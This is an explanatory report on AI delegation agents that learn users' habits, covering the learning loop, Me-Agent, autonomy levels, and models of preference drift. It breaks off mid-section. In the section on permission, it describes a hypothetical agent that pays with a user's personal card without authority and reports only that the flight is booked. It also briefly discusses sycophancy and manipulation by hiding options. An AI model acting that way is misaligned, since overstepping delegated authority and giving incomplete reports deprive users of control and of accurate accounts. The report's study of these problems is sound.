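# User control and safeguards for AI agents that adapt to a user's habits

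## Agents that act for a user and learn from past behaviour

A delegation agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, such as by booking a flight, ordering groceries or sending a message, rather than only giving advice. Today's delegation agents mostly run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers connect the model to other software so that it can call a booking service, click through a website or tap through phone apps. Consumer versions are recent. *Personal Agents*, AI Engineer's guide for developers, dates Google's announcement of background tasks on Android phones to February 2026. The feature was a limited preview, at first for food, groceries and rides, and the user could watch the agent, take over or stop it.

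An agent that acts for a user saves more work if it also learns how the user likes things done, because the user does not have to keep explaining the same wishes. In behaviour adaptation, the agent adjusts its style, initiative and decisions to the patterns it has seen in one user. This also lets it act more often without asking, based on a picture of the user that may be wrong or out of date. People disagree about whether this makes user control more or less necessary.

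### Advice, rankings and actions

When a delegation agent misjudges its user, it may buy a ticket the user doesn't want. A chatbot that makes the same mistake gives an unsuitable answer, which the user can ignore. A recommender system, which orders the products in an online shop or the films on a streaming service, gives an unsuitable list, but the user still chooses from it.

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built test websites modelled on six familiar kinds of site, including a shop, a flight search and a restaurant guide. Each had a small recommender that only scored the items from 0 to 100 and reordered them. The agents then searched, filtered, compared and picked an item themselves. The boundary between recommending and acting is not sharp in practice, since a chatbot with access to a payment service becomes a delegation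 agent when it pays for something.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, expresses the difference between an ordinary agent and a personalised one as an extra variable in the agent's policy. An ordinary agent follows a policy π(a | s, h), which gives the probability of each action a, given the state s of the outside world and the agent's internal state h, which includes the task so far. A personalised agent follows π(a | s, h, p), where p stands for the user's preferences, so the same request can lead to different actions for different people. The agent doesn't have access to the true p and has to estimate it from data about the user. This estimate is the core of the user model, which is whatever the agent has stored or inferred about the user, in memory, in a profile or in trained weights.

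### The learning loop

Take a user whose agent has booked the cheapest available flight 40 times, each time with the user's approval. The user now has a small child and wants short journeys. The agent's learning runs in a loop:

1. The agent records its own actions and the user's edits and refusals. Some signals are explicit, such as a correction or a rating, and others are implicit, such as how quickly the user responds. Edits are especially informative, because they show what the user would have preferred. Here the record holds 40 cheap bookings, 40 approvals and no edits.
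2. It infers a pattern. "Takes the cheapest flight" fits all 40 cases.
3. It stores the pattern in the user model, perhaps as a sentence of plain text, perhaps as a list of numbers.
4. When the user asks for a flight next month, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant to the new task.
5. It acts, and picks the cheapest fare, which involves two changes and a night in an airport.
6. It treats the user's reaction as new evidence, and the loop starts again.

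The last step is the weak point. AI Engineer notes that acceptance is ambiguous evidence, because people often take the first adequate option when searching takes effort, and that silence is even weaker evidence. If a tired parent approves the booking without reading the itinerary, the record becomes 41 out of 41. The loop doesn't account for the child unless the user mentions the child, changes the booking or refuses it.

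Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of data that should balance each other: historical data, from which the agent learns who the user is, and data from the current interaction, from which it learns how to act now. A short request supplies very little data about the current interaction, so the agent relies on the history for the rest.

Agents that learn from a user's behaviour are much older than LLMs. In July 1994, Tom Mitchell, Rich Caruana and colleagues described Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned scheduling habits from ordinary calendar use and made suggestions that users could override. A handful of people had used it for about five user-years in total. When a user cut a proposed 60-minute meeting to 30 minutes, the program learned from the correction, though one correction is not enough to tell whether the user wanted a new default or just one short meeting.

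### Me-Agent, a worked example

*Me-Agent* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a phone, with a focus on vague requests. When a user says "play my favourite song", the agent has to infer both the app and the song from past behaviour. Me-Agent does this without retraining the underlying model. It stores everything it learns about the user as text, either in the model's instructions (the prompt) or in a separate memory.

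At the prompt level, learning has four stages. The system first attempts the same task several times (twice in the reported experiments), with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A "personal reward model" then scores each attempt between 0 and 1 from its screenshots. Next, an LLM summarises the attempts, compares the good with the bad and writes short lessons, listing user preferences first and then practical details such as the position of a search button. Finally, the system merges the new lessons into its existing pool by adding, updating, deleting or keeping entries. A typical entry records that the user prefers QQ Music, a Chinese music streaming app.

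The reward model mostly measures execution, though its name suggests a little more. Wang and colleagues introduce it as a way to rank responses by how well they fit the user's preferences, but it scores whether the attempt reached the goal, whether the steps were valid, whether the result is visible and whether errors occurred. An attempt can do well on all four and still deliver something the user no longer wants.

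Me-Agent's memory has two levels. The upper level lists the user's apps by purpose, such as music, shopping or navigation. The lower level holds, for each app, the sequences of taps that worked before and the content the user tends to choose, which the system updates by counting how often each choice occurs. If the user names an app, Me-Agent always uses it. Otherwise, it takes the app in the right category with the highest estimated preference. For a phrase like "my favourite", it retrieves the most similar entries from that app's memory, and the LLM picks one.

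An agent that always takes the top-ranked option treats a user's tendency as a rule. In one of the prompts, the example user prefers QQ Music 75% of the time, and the agent is told to use QQ Music by default. The agent's actions then no longer reflect the other quarter of the user's choices, though the user may have had good reasons for them.

For the evaluation, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called User FingerTip, with 60 users and 33 apps. Each user contributes 15 requests for learning and 5 for testing. The comparison systems, Mobile-Agent-v2 and Mobile-Agent-E, are phone agents that do not model a user's preferences.

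| Measure | Me-Agent | Mobile-Agent-v2 | Mobile-Agent-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request omits the app: chose the user's app | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Request omits the app: completed the whole task | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Request omits app and content: chose the user's app | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Request omits app and content: completed the whole task | 50% | 30% | 12.5% |

The gap is wide, though such round figures probably come from a modest number of runs. On a general set of difficult tasks across several apps, Me-Agent achieved 89.3% of the sub-goals against 63.9% for Mobile-Agent-E, but it fully completed fewer tasks, 60.0% against 66.7%. Wang and colleagues also ran Me-Agent with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. It always chose the right app, but its rate of full success on the vaguest requests ranged from 40% to 93.7% depending on the model. All three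 models are well behind those of late 2026, so the low completion rates should not count for much today.

The system's perfect score for choosing the app shows that an agent can learn a habit from 15 requests, but not that following the habit was what the user wanted on the day. The benchmark defines the correct answer as the app the user has used most often in that category, so a system that repeats the habit scores 100%, and the test includes no user whose circumstances have changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the system does not consider factors such as location or mood, and may serve the user poorly when the situation departs from the usual pattern. The instructions for maintaining the lesson pool nevertheless forbid deleting a user preference "unless absolutely necessary", and an update can replace an old entry only if new evidence contradicts it.

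### Five roles for the user

The damage a wrong default can do depends on when the user can see the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability. A program that only does arithmetic but runs unattended all day has much more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step.

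The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. With the flight as the task, they look like this:

- Operator: the user plans the trip and does most of the searching. The agent helps on request, for instance by summarising fares, and carries out nothing that the user has not approved.
- Collaborator: both work from a shared plan. The agent might compare fares while the user looks at hotels, and the user can edit the agent's shortlist or take over its work at any point.
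- Consultant: the agent runs the search and the booking, and asks for preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking direct control.
- Approver: the agent settles on a flight by itself and turns to the user only for a password, an obstacle or a signature on a consequential step such as payment.
- Observer: the agent buys the ticket. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

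For the parent in the example, the step from consultant to approver matters most. The agent asks a consultant an open question, such as whether journey time matters, and the parent mentions the child in the answer. An approver only gets a finished itinerary and a button to approve it. The itinerary shows the two changes, but after 40 unremarkable approvals few people would read it closely. An observer learns about the two changes from the log.

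The essay treats the level of autonomy as a deliberate decision by the developer. Behaviour adaptation complicates this, because Xu and colleagues expect the agent's initiative to adapt too. Once the agent has stored the answer to a question, it can skip the question. A user who was a consultant in January may be an approver by June, even though nobody changed a setting and the user granted no new permission, since a learned preference does not count as one.

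### The claim and the opposing thought

In their survey, Xu and colleagues write that more autonomous behaviour adaptation "increases the need for controllable personalization and safeguards against misalignment". Misalignment here means that the agent behaves differently from how the user wants. On controllable personalisation, they call elsewhere in the survey for interfaces that let users inspect, edit and manage what an agent has stored about them.

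A few lines earlier, the same passage makes a contrasting point, that an agent which learns a user's stable routines "while remaining responsive to evolving goals" reduces the supervision and mental effort that delegation requires.

Xu and colleagues cite two studies for the claim, but neither tests it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave four web agents 14 tasks, with a user's values or preferences written into the instructions. The values influenced what the agents chose, but discount badges and similar cues often overrode them. When the user valued frugality, agents shopping for headphones consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. This is good evidence that telling an agent what a user values does not guarantee that it will act on those values. But every run started afresh, so the agents had no history to adapt to.

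In the same study, agents given no preference leaned towards cheap products, and every milk and headphone purchase fell within the cheapest 40% of the options. Shoes and flights may differ, but an agent with this leaning could have produced the long run of cheap bookings among the 40 flights even if the user never cared much about price. Once the user approved those bookings, the agent's own default would have been recorded as the user's preference.

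In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with simulated users who had fixed preferences about interaction, such as wanting questions only at the start. When they rewarded task success alone, the agent became worse at respecting these preferences, and its score for doing so fell from 69 to 57 points on a code-search task. Sun and colleagues want agents that are easier to supervise, and in their ethics statement they call for human oversight because users may come to rely on the agent too much. However, they did not test whether an agent that adapts more also needs more oversight. In a trial with 33 people who had programming experience, the better-adapted agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the comparison models.

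The claim therefore has to rest on argument and on evidence from elsewhere. It is more compatible with the opposing view than the wording suggests, because the two count different things. Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings a year. At first it gets 20 wrong, and the user checks all 100 and catches every mistake. Later it gets only 3 wrong, and the user has stopped checking. The user has saved 100 checks and the agent makes 17 fewer mistakes, as the opposing view predicts. But 3 wrong bookings now go through, up from none, and the user needs some way to notice, stop or reverse them.

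The figure of 3 also assumes that the user's needs stay the same. The opposing argument holds only if the agent keeps responding to changes in the user's goals, and the agent can't tell from a record of 40 approved bookings that the user has had a child. After the birth, the cheapest flight may be the wrong choice nearly every time, but the user stopped checking the bookings months earlier.

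## Habits, preferences and goals

A record of 40 cheap flights shows what the parent did. It leaves open whether the parent likes cheap flights, wants one next month or thinks thrift important. Everyday speech runs these together, so some definitions are needed:

- A habit is a regularity in what the user has done, whether or not the user would endorse it. Booking the cheapest fare is a habit.
- A preference is a ranking of options in a given context. The parent may rank a cheap flight with two changes above a direct one when travelling alone, and the other way round when travelling with the child.
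- A goal is an outcome the user now wants and would stand by on reflection, such as getting home on Thursday before the child's bedtime.
- A value is a relatively stable principle about what is desirable, such as frugality or care for the environment.

The distinction between preferences and the goals and values behind them matters because the same value can support opposite choices. A user who has booked the cheap flight for years to save money may book the direct one for the same reason once the cheap flight means paying for an airport hotel.

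The word "preference" has several meanings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it and a considered judgement that it is better. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) make a related distinction in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Revealed preferences are those that best explain what a user does, stated preferences are those the user reports, and deep preferences would best satisfy the user's deeper values and commitments. Behaviour alone gives an agent evidence of the user's revealed preferences.

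Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons. In their model, a person judges the options by separate standards (here price, journey time and comfort), weighs the results to suit the situation, and then decides. The birth of a child can change the weights without changing the standards. A list of past bookings contains only the decisions, so an agent that learns from it has little basis for predicting what the parent would choose under new weights.

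### Over-accommodation

Over-accommodation means acting on a learned pattern when the user's present request or goal calls for something else. It differs from misprediction, in which an agent expects a parent to choose a cheap flight but the parent, offered both, takes a direct one. An agent can predict correctly and still over-accommodate, for example if the tired parent approves the cheap itinerary as expected and regrets it at the airport. A test of predictive accuracy, such as the Me-Agent benchmark, can therefore count over-accommodation as success.

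An agent can flatter a user, which AI researchers call sycophancy, without having learned any pattern in the user's behavior. If a parent with a pushchair proposes a 35-minute connection and the agent praises the plan, it is telling the parent what they would like to hear. An agent that is too accommodating may not please anyone.

Manipulation influences what the user wants or believes. An agent that left direct flights off the shortlist so that the parent would keep choosing cheap ones would be manipulating the parent. Over-accommodation can occur even when the agent shows every option, although an agent that keeps repeating a habit may also strengthen it.

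### From repetition to preference

An agent that adapts to behaviour relies on a chain of reasoning, usually without spelling it out:

1. The user has done X repeatedly.
2. So the user prefers X.
3. So the user wants X done now.
4. So the agent may do X.

The move from repetition to preference has something going for it, since people do mostly choose things for reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the formula that AI researchers most often use for it, called Boltzmann rationality:

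P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the user makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is how good the user expects the result to be. The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. When β is zero, the user chooses at random, and when it is very high, the user almost never makes a mistake.

With two options, A and B, the odds of choosing A are exp(β(U_A − U_B)), where U_A and U_B are their expected utilities and β reflects how carefully the user chooses. The example user in Me-Agent's prompt chose QQ Music 75% of the time. That gives odds of 3 to 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1.1. The choices don't show whether the user has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a slight preference and chooses carefully. If a user picks the cheap flight 40 times out of 40, the best-fitting value of this product has no upper limit, so the agent will treat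 the preference as enormously strong unless the designer sets one.

Habits make this problem worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research that explains habits as a way to avoid effortful planning when time is short. The user works out the answer once and then reuses it. If the parent compared fares properly on the first trip and never again, the other 39 bookings add very little evidence about what the parent prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human choice that account for limited time and attention and give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

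The agent may also be wrong about which options the user was choosing between. For example, a consultant works for four years for an employer that allows only the cheapest fare and one hotel chain, then leaves to work alone. The agent keeps booking the same chain because it has learned a habit that came from the employer's rules. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an observing system may assume comparisons the user never made, and so infer preferences the user never expressed.

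The case is harder if the consultant has come to like the chain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. The consultant's preference is now real, though its origin is dubious. It would be odd for an agent to refuse to book the hotel for that reason, but it could reasonably mention once that the old rule no longer applies.

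### The late-night shopper

A user buys clothes on their phone after midnight several times a week and regrets most of the purchases by morning. An agent learns the pattern and starts filling a shopping basket at 12:30 a.m.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a distinction that fits this case. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy the jacket. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A second-order volition is narrower: it is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand patients better, without wanting the craving to lead to taking the drug.

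Three shoppers who want the same jacket could have identical purchase records but different attitudes toward that desire. One wishes it had no power over her, another is happy to be a person who buys jackets at midnight, and the third has no view on the matter (Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton). A goal, in the sense used here, is close to a desire backed by a second-order volition, meaning that the person wants that desire to move them to act. Purchase records do not show whether a desire has this backing.

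In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a similar conflict in browsing. They begin with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

In the model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of the user. Each item in a feed appeals to system 1 with probability p, and if it does, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the user consumes p/(1 − p) more than that.

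For example, suppose each wanted item is worth 3 units to the user, and the time spent on each item consumed is worth 1 unit. If q is 0.8, the user wants 5 items. If p is 0.9, the user consumes 9 more, which makes 14, and the visit is worth 15 − 14 = 1. If the platform then finds more compulsive content and p rises to 0.95, the user consumes 24 items and the visit is worth 15 − 24 = −9. Consumption rises by about 70%, but the user is worse off. A user who foresees this stays away, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues account for heavy users who suddenly quit.

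The model is theoretical and concerns feeds rather than shops. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that autoplay, the feature that starts the next video by itself, makes system 2 less likely to regain control. A delegation agent that fills the basket and completes the payment would probably have the same effect on a shopper, because it removes the minutes of typing in which she might have changed her mind.

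### From preference to what the user wants now

Even a correctly inferred preference may not apply to the current situation. Long and Chilton (2026) give a hypothetical example in *SPEAR*, a position paper on how people and agents stay aligned in everyday use. A company payment account is unavailable for a work trip, so the user tells the agent to use a personal card "this time" and plans to claim the money back. The agent proposes the personal card again on the next two trips, and the user accepts each time because it is convenient. The workaround becomes routine, and the user keeps paying the employer's travel costs upfront and filing claims for them.

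The agent was right that the user would rather use the personal card than not travel. That preference held while the company account was down, and it may hold again if the account fails again. But the original instruction applied only to "this time" and gave a reason, and a tally of which card paid for which flight records neither. The agent then treats each acceptance as new evidence for the default, although the user accepted largely because the agent had proposed it.

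Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask the user whether to reverse a choice when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, it could ask whether to switch back to the company account once that account is available again. To do this, the agent has to store the reason along with the choice and check whether it still applies. That is feasible for a payment account, because software can look up its status, but when a user's goals change over time, there is often no signal that the agent can see.

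### From what the user wants to what the agent may do

A user may want to carry out a habit personally even when it reflects a preference, the user would defend it and it serves a current goal. Suppose a user has bought a sister's birthday present from the same small bookshop for nine years, although online shops are cheaper and faster. The user prefers the bookshop, wants a present this week and would defend the habit by saying that the shop is worth supporting and that the owner knows what the sister reads. But the user may also want to choose the book in person, and an agent that ordered one would take over the part of the habit that matters to the user.

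Knowing what a user wants does not give an agent permission to do it. A personal assistant may know that the boss signs every contract of a certain type and still have no right to sign one. Long and Chilton illustrate this with a second version of the payment example. The agent is asked to book a conference flight, finds that the company account has expired, pays with the personal card saved on the page and reports only that the flight is booked. It has treated authority to book the flight as authority to choose how to pay. The user might well have agreed to the card, but the agent still had no authority to use it.

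An agent can easily use habits to settle small details of a task the user has already delegated. A user who has handed over the weekly grocery order has also delegated the choice of milk, so the agent can follow their habit of buying semi-skimmed. The agent's authority comes from the delegation, and the habit only helps the agent use it well. A longer record of buying milk would not entitle the agent to change the delivery address.

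### The paternalism objection

One objection is that the agent has no standing to decide that a habit is not a goal. The shopper has spent her own money on jackets for two years, while the agent has only a theory about what she would want if she thought harder. People have often used talk of a truer self as an excuse for ignoring what a person plainly does and asks for. A company could use the same excuse by claiming that the user's deeper goal is to be healthy, save money or buy a subscription.

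Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat those of system 2 as the "actual" ones. Their equations follow from that choice and can't justify it. Frankfurt's hierarchy has a related weakness, because a second-order desire is still a desire and may be less authentic than the first-order one. For example, the shopper may enjoy her purchases, and her wish to stop may come from a parent who thought clothes were vanity.

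People's own reports don't settle the matter either. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that people misremember what they did and describe themselves in flattering terms. The researchers set deep preferences aside, partly because these are the hardest to elicit. They also distinguish agents that act as proxies, which should replicate the user's attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk developers largely fix. A user who wants a proxy has particularly good reason to object if the agent starts trying to improve her.

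Habits usually serve people well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who object to inferring everything from choices, accept that people can generally say how they weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries or plan travel. An agent that questioned every such choice would be a nuisance.

The objection holds against an agent that overrules the user. An agent that cancels the shopper's order because it has decided she doesn't really want the jacket has no better claim to know her goal than she does. The objection is much weaker against an agent that asks. An agent can doubt that a habit reflects the shopper's goal without claiming to know what her goal is, so it can ask her what she wants and then do what she says.

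An agent that acts on a user's habit is also judging what the user wants. When it fills the basket at 12:30, or books the cheapest flight for a parent with a baby, it assumes that the habit is a goal. The objection that an agent has no standing to judge what the user wants therefore applies whether or not it follows the habit.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that asking users about a habit can place little burden on them. In the model, suggesting a break has little effect on someone who still wants more content, because system 2 chooses to continue, but it gives system 2 a chance to leave if the person has stayed only on impulse. A question to the midnight shopper should work similarly, and if she endorses her habit, she loses only a few seconds. The host in their example doesn't have to ban crisps, and can keep refilling the salad bowl without asking.

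Still, asking doesn't remove the problem entirely. The shopper may give one answer at half past midnight and another at nine in the morning, so the agent's choice of when to ask can influence the result. The choice of which habits to question can also imply a judgement about how people should live, for example if the agent questions late-night orders for clothes but never for books. Choosing habits by how serious a mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo would reduce this bias. Letting the shopper set rules in advance, such as holding all orders placed after midnight until morning, would also reduce it. But if she then demands the jacket at one in the morning, the agent has two conflicting instructions from her, and the distinction between asking and overruling doesn't settle which one it should follow.

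### When the agent knows what the user values

A user's answer helps only if the agent remembers it and acts on it. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 research papers. One is that an agent's memory should hold the user's goals and values as well as past actions. Three evaluators rated nine deployed agents, including ChatGPT and Claude, on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), and the average for this principle was −0.50. This was a small inspection by experts rather than a study of users, but it suggests that the products don't yet follow this principle well.

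Storing a user's values is not enough either, since discount badges often overrode the values that Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave their web agents. The instructions for the 14 tasks described the user as Sarah, aged 30, with one of 12 personas. Six were values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The other six were preferences, such as vegan products, luxury or support for local businesses. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all old by late 2026. They produced 427 usable runs, 55 of them without a persona.

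The personas changed both what the agents chose and how they moved through the sites. Personas that valued universalism led agents to organic products, and those that valued tradition led them to family-owned businesses. Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared runs by the pairs of consecutive actions they contained, such as a search followed by a filter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.17 for runs with the same persona and 0.08 for runs with different ones. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.17 is low, so the agents' behaviour still varied widely under the same persona.

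Agents given a value tended to reason about what it might mean on the current page, whereas agents given a preference mostly went straight to a matching search or filter. In some runs, the agent's actions did not match its reasoning. With tradition as the value, for example, an agent would plan to look for a long-established café, then filter for ratings above four stars and take the first result.

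Six of the 14 tasks carried promotional badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. On these tasks the agents took far fewer steps before they settled on an item:

| Average steps per run | Value persona, no badges | Value persona, badges | Preference persona, no badges | Preference persona, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
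| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

The differences for Operator were not statistically significant. Shopping tasks were shorter than car rentals, but the effect remained when Gebreegziabher and colleagues controlled for task type.

Runs that matched the persona took on average 1.77 more steps than runs that went against it, which fits the idea that badges cut the search short, although an agent may also finish quickly because it finds a suitable item at once. Gebreegziabher and colleagues write that discounts and advertisements "frequently" overrode a persona, but they give no percentage, and one can't be worked out from the step counts.

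The experiment tested stated personas rather than habits learned over months, so it supports the claim by Xu and colleagues only indirectly. If agents lose track of a value they have just read, there is little reason to trust them with one they had to infer. But a learned habit such as "buys what is on offer" is more like a preference than a value. It is specific and easy to match to a filter or a badge, so agents may follow it more faithfully than they followed frugality, even when the user wants something else.

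## How an agent keeps up when the user's goals change

Preference drift is a change over time in what the user wants, and it makes older evidence misleading. For example, the parent's 40 cheap bookings became poor evidence about the next trip once the child was born. How soon the agent detects the change depends largely on how it weighs old evidence against new.

### What 40 approvals do to an estimate

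Suppose the agent estimates one number, the probability that the user wants the cheapest flight. A standard method starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In effect, the agent starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary override (an act by which the user stops, reverses or replaces the agent's choice). After a approvals and b overrides, the estimate is

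(1 + a) / (2 + a + b)

With 40 approvals and no overrides, the estimate is 41/42, or about 0.98. Suppose also that the agent books without asking whenever the estimate is above 0.9. In practice, this threshold would depend on how bad a wrong booking is compared with the nuisance of a question.

After the birth, the parent overrides every cheap booking. Three overrides lower the estimate to 0.91, and the agent still books without asking. The fourth lowers it to 0.89, and the agent starts asking again. Its best guess is still that the parent wants the cheapest flight, and it takes 41 overrides for the estimate to fall below one half.

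The formula works well for a user whose preferences never change, but it doesn't account for the order of events. It gives the same estimate for 40 approvals followed by four overrides as for four overrides scattered over 44 trips, although the first pattern suggests a change of mind and the second suggests occasional exceptions.

One simple remedy is to multiply both counts by 0.9 before adding each new observation. An approval from ten trips ago then counts for about a third of a new one, and the approvals can never add up to more than 10, however long the history.

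| | Fixed counts | Counts multiplied by 0.9 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals before the agent first acts alone | 9 | 16 |
| Estimate after 40 approvals | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Overrides before it asks again | 4 | 1 |
| Overrides before the estimate falls below one half | 41 | 7 |
| After a single override, approvals before it acts alone again | 0 | 16 |

The last row shows the main drawback of forgetting. It covers a different user, who wants the cheapest flight on 19 trips out of 20 and pays more on every twentieth to reach a family event on time. In the long run, the agent with fixed counts estimates a probability of about 0.95 that this user wants the cheapest flight, so it books every trip without asking and makes one mistake in 20. The agent that forgets asks the user about 17 of every 20 trips. Its estimate becomes high enough to book without asking just before the next family event,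 so one of the three bookings it makes alone is wrong.

Faster forgetting makes this worse. If the multiplier is 0.875 or lower, no number of approvals in a row can raise the estimate above 0.9, so the agent always asks.

### When silence counts as approval

So far, the parent has corrected every wrong booking. But an agent that books without asking often gets no reaction, and a simple design counts the silence as approval. Suppose the parent notices only one wrong booking in five. Every five mistakes then add one override and four approvals to the record.

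With fixed counts, the agent makes between 26 and 35 wrong bookings before it asks again, depending on which one of every five bookings the parent notices. That is two to three years of monthly flights. The estimate never falls below 0.8, because four fifths of the new evidence looks like approval. The agent never concludes that the parent's wishes have changed, even though every booking since the birth has been wrong.

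Forgetting old evidence solves part of the problem. The agent asks the user after the first override, which comes after at most five wrong bookings. If it didn't ask, its estimate would settle between about 0.71 and 0.78, and forgetting faster doesn't help much when the new evidence is mislabeled.

The agent could ignore silence. With fixed counts, it would then ask after 16 to 20 wrong bookings, which is better but still slow. If it also kept shrinking its counts, it would ask after two unanswered bookings and would soon ask about roughly three in four bookings, even for a user whose wishes had not changed.

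The parent's silence gives the agent some information. If the parent notices one wrong booking in five, silence follows every right booking and four fifths of the wrong ones, so it is only 1.25 times as likely after a right booking as after a wrong one. A careful agent would count it as very weak approval. How weak depends on how often the parent notices mistakes, which the agent can hardly learn without sometimes asking about bookings the parent let pass.

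### Looking for signs of change

Instead of forgetting at a constant rate, an agent can look for evidence that something has changed. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, compare a fast estimate of the user with a slow one. Their mechanism, PAMU, works on a measurement p_t taken at each turn t of a conversation:

1. The fast estimate, SW_t, is the plain average of the last W measurements (a sliding window).
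2. The slow estimate is a moving average that keeps most of its previous value: EMA_t = β · EMA_{t−1} + (1 − β) · p_t, where β is between 0 and 1.
3. A weighted mix of the two, λ · SW_t + (1 − λ) · EMA_t, serves as the current estimate of the preference.
4. The gap between them, |SW_t − EMA_t|, serves as the change signal. PAMU divides it by a measure of how much the two averages vary, and when the result passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its instructions to the language model.

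In the flight example, an approval counts as 1 and an override as 0, the window is five trips, and β = 0.9. Both averages start at about 1. If the parent overrides one booking and then goes back to approving, the raw gap peaks at about 0.13. If the parent overrides every booking, the gap is 0.10 after the first, 0.21 after the second and 0.33 after the third. A single exception would therefore not cross a threshold of 0.2, but a lasting change would cross it at the second override. Two unrelated exceptions within five trips would also cross it.

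PAMU, the published system, measures tone, response length, emotional tone, information density and formality, and turns them into an instruction, such as to answer briefly and humorously. It doesn't handle bookings. In their survey, Xu and colleagues class tone and similar traits as behavioural preferences, which are often stable across tasks, while topical preferences, such as likes and dislikes, vary more with context. PAMU therefore tracks the kind of preference that probably changes less.

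The evidence for PAMU is thin. Sun, Zhang and Zeng added it to existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of 50 dialogues averaging about 300 turns each. On questions about time, with the small model LLaMA 7B, the best memory system's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) rose from 17.6 to 23.2. A combined score for the same system was 22.4 with the full mechanism, 16.2 without the change signal and 19.5 with a fixed profile taken from the first five turns. Following the user's changes therefore added about three points over using the fixed profile. LoCoMo's questions test whether the system remembers the dialogue, not whether it acts on what the user now wants.

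The only direct demonstration is a scripted five-turn conversation in which the user first wants something short and funny, then asks for detailed help with a serious task. Human raters judged the style consistent 94% of the time with PAMU and 35% of the time without it. But this user announced the change, and the parent in the flight example may never do that.

*RGMem* (2025) describes a more cautious system that revises its profile of the user only when enough evidence has accumulated. This protects the profile from one-off exceptions, but the agent makes more wrong bookings for the parent while the evidence builds up.

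### Expecting change in advance

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, begin from a formula that treats change as something to expect. Suppose z is the user's current state of preference and o_t is the latest thing the agent has observed. For a list of possible states, the agent's belief b_t follows

b_t(z) ∝ p(o_t | z) · Σ p(z | z′) b_{t−1}(z′)

The sum runs over the states z′ the user may have been in before. The term p(z | z′) is the chance of moving from state z′ to state z between observations. The factor p(o_t | z) is the chance of observation o_t if the user is now in state z. A learner that assumes fixed preferences gives any change of state a probability of zero.

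Suppose the parent is in one of two states. In the first, the parent wants the cheapest flight on 95% of trips, and in the second, on 5%. If the agent assumes the state never changes, each approval of the cheapest flight multiplies the odds of the first state over the second by 19, and each override divides them by 19. After 40 approvals, it therefore takes 40 overrides to make the two states equally likely again.

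If the agent now assumes a 1% chance that the parent's preference changes before each trip, then after 40 approvals it estimates a 0.94 probability that the parent will want the cheapest flight next time. One override lowers this to 0.79, so the agent asks on the next trip. A second override would lower it to 0.23. If the parent approves the cheapest flight, the estimate returns to 0.93 and the agent can act alone again after one question, whereas the agent that multiplied its counts by 0.9 needed 16 approvals.

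This learner handles both exceptions and real changes better than either set of counts, but only because it starts with more assumptions. Someone has to choose the 1% and the 95%, and the two states cannot represent a parent who wants to take the train.

HabitusMem doesn't calculate these probabilities. Lu and colleagues use the formula to decide what a memory should contain, and a language model writes the memory as text. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations it covers) and its status, which is active, superseded or retracted. For the parent, two records might look like this:

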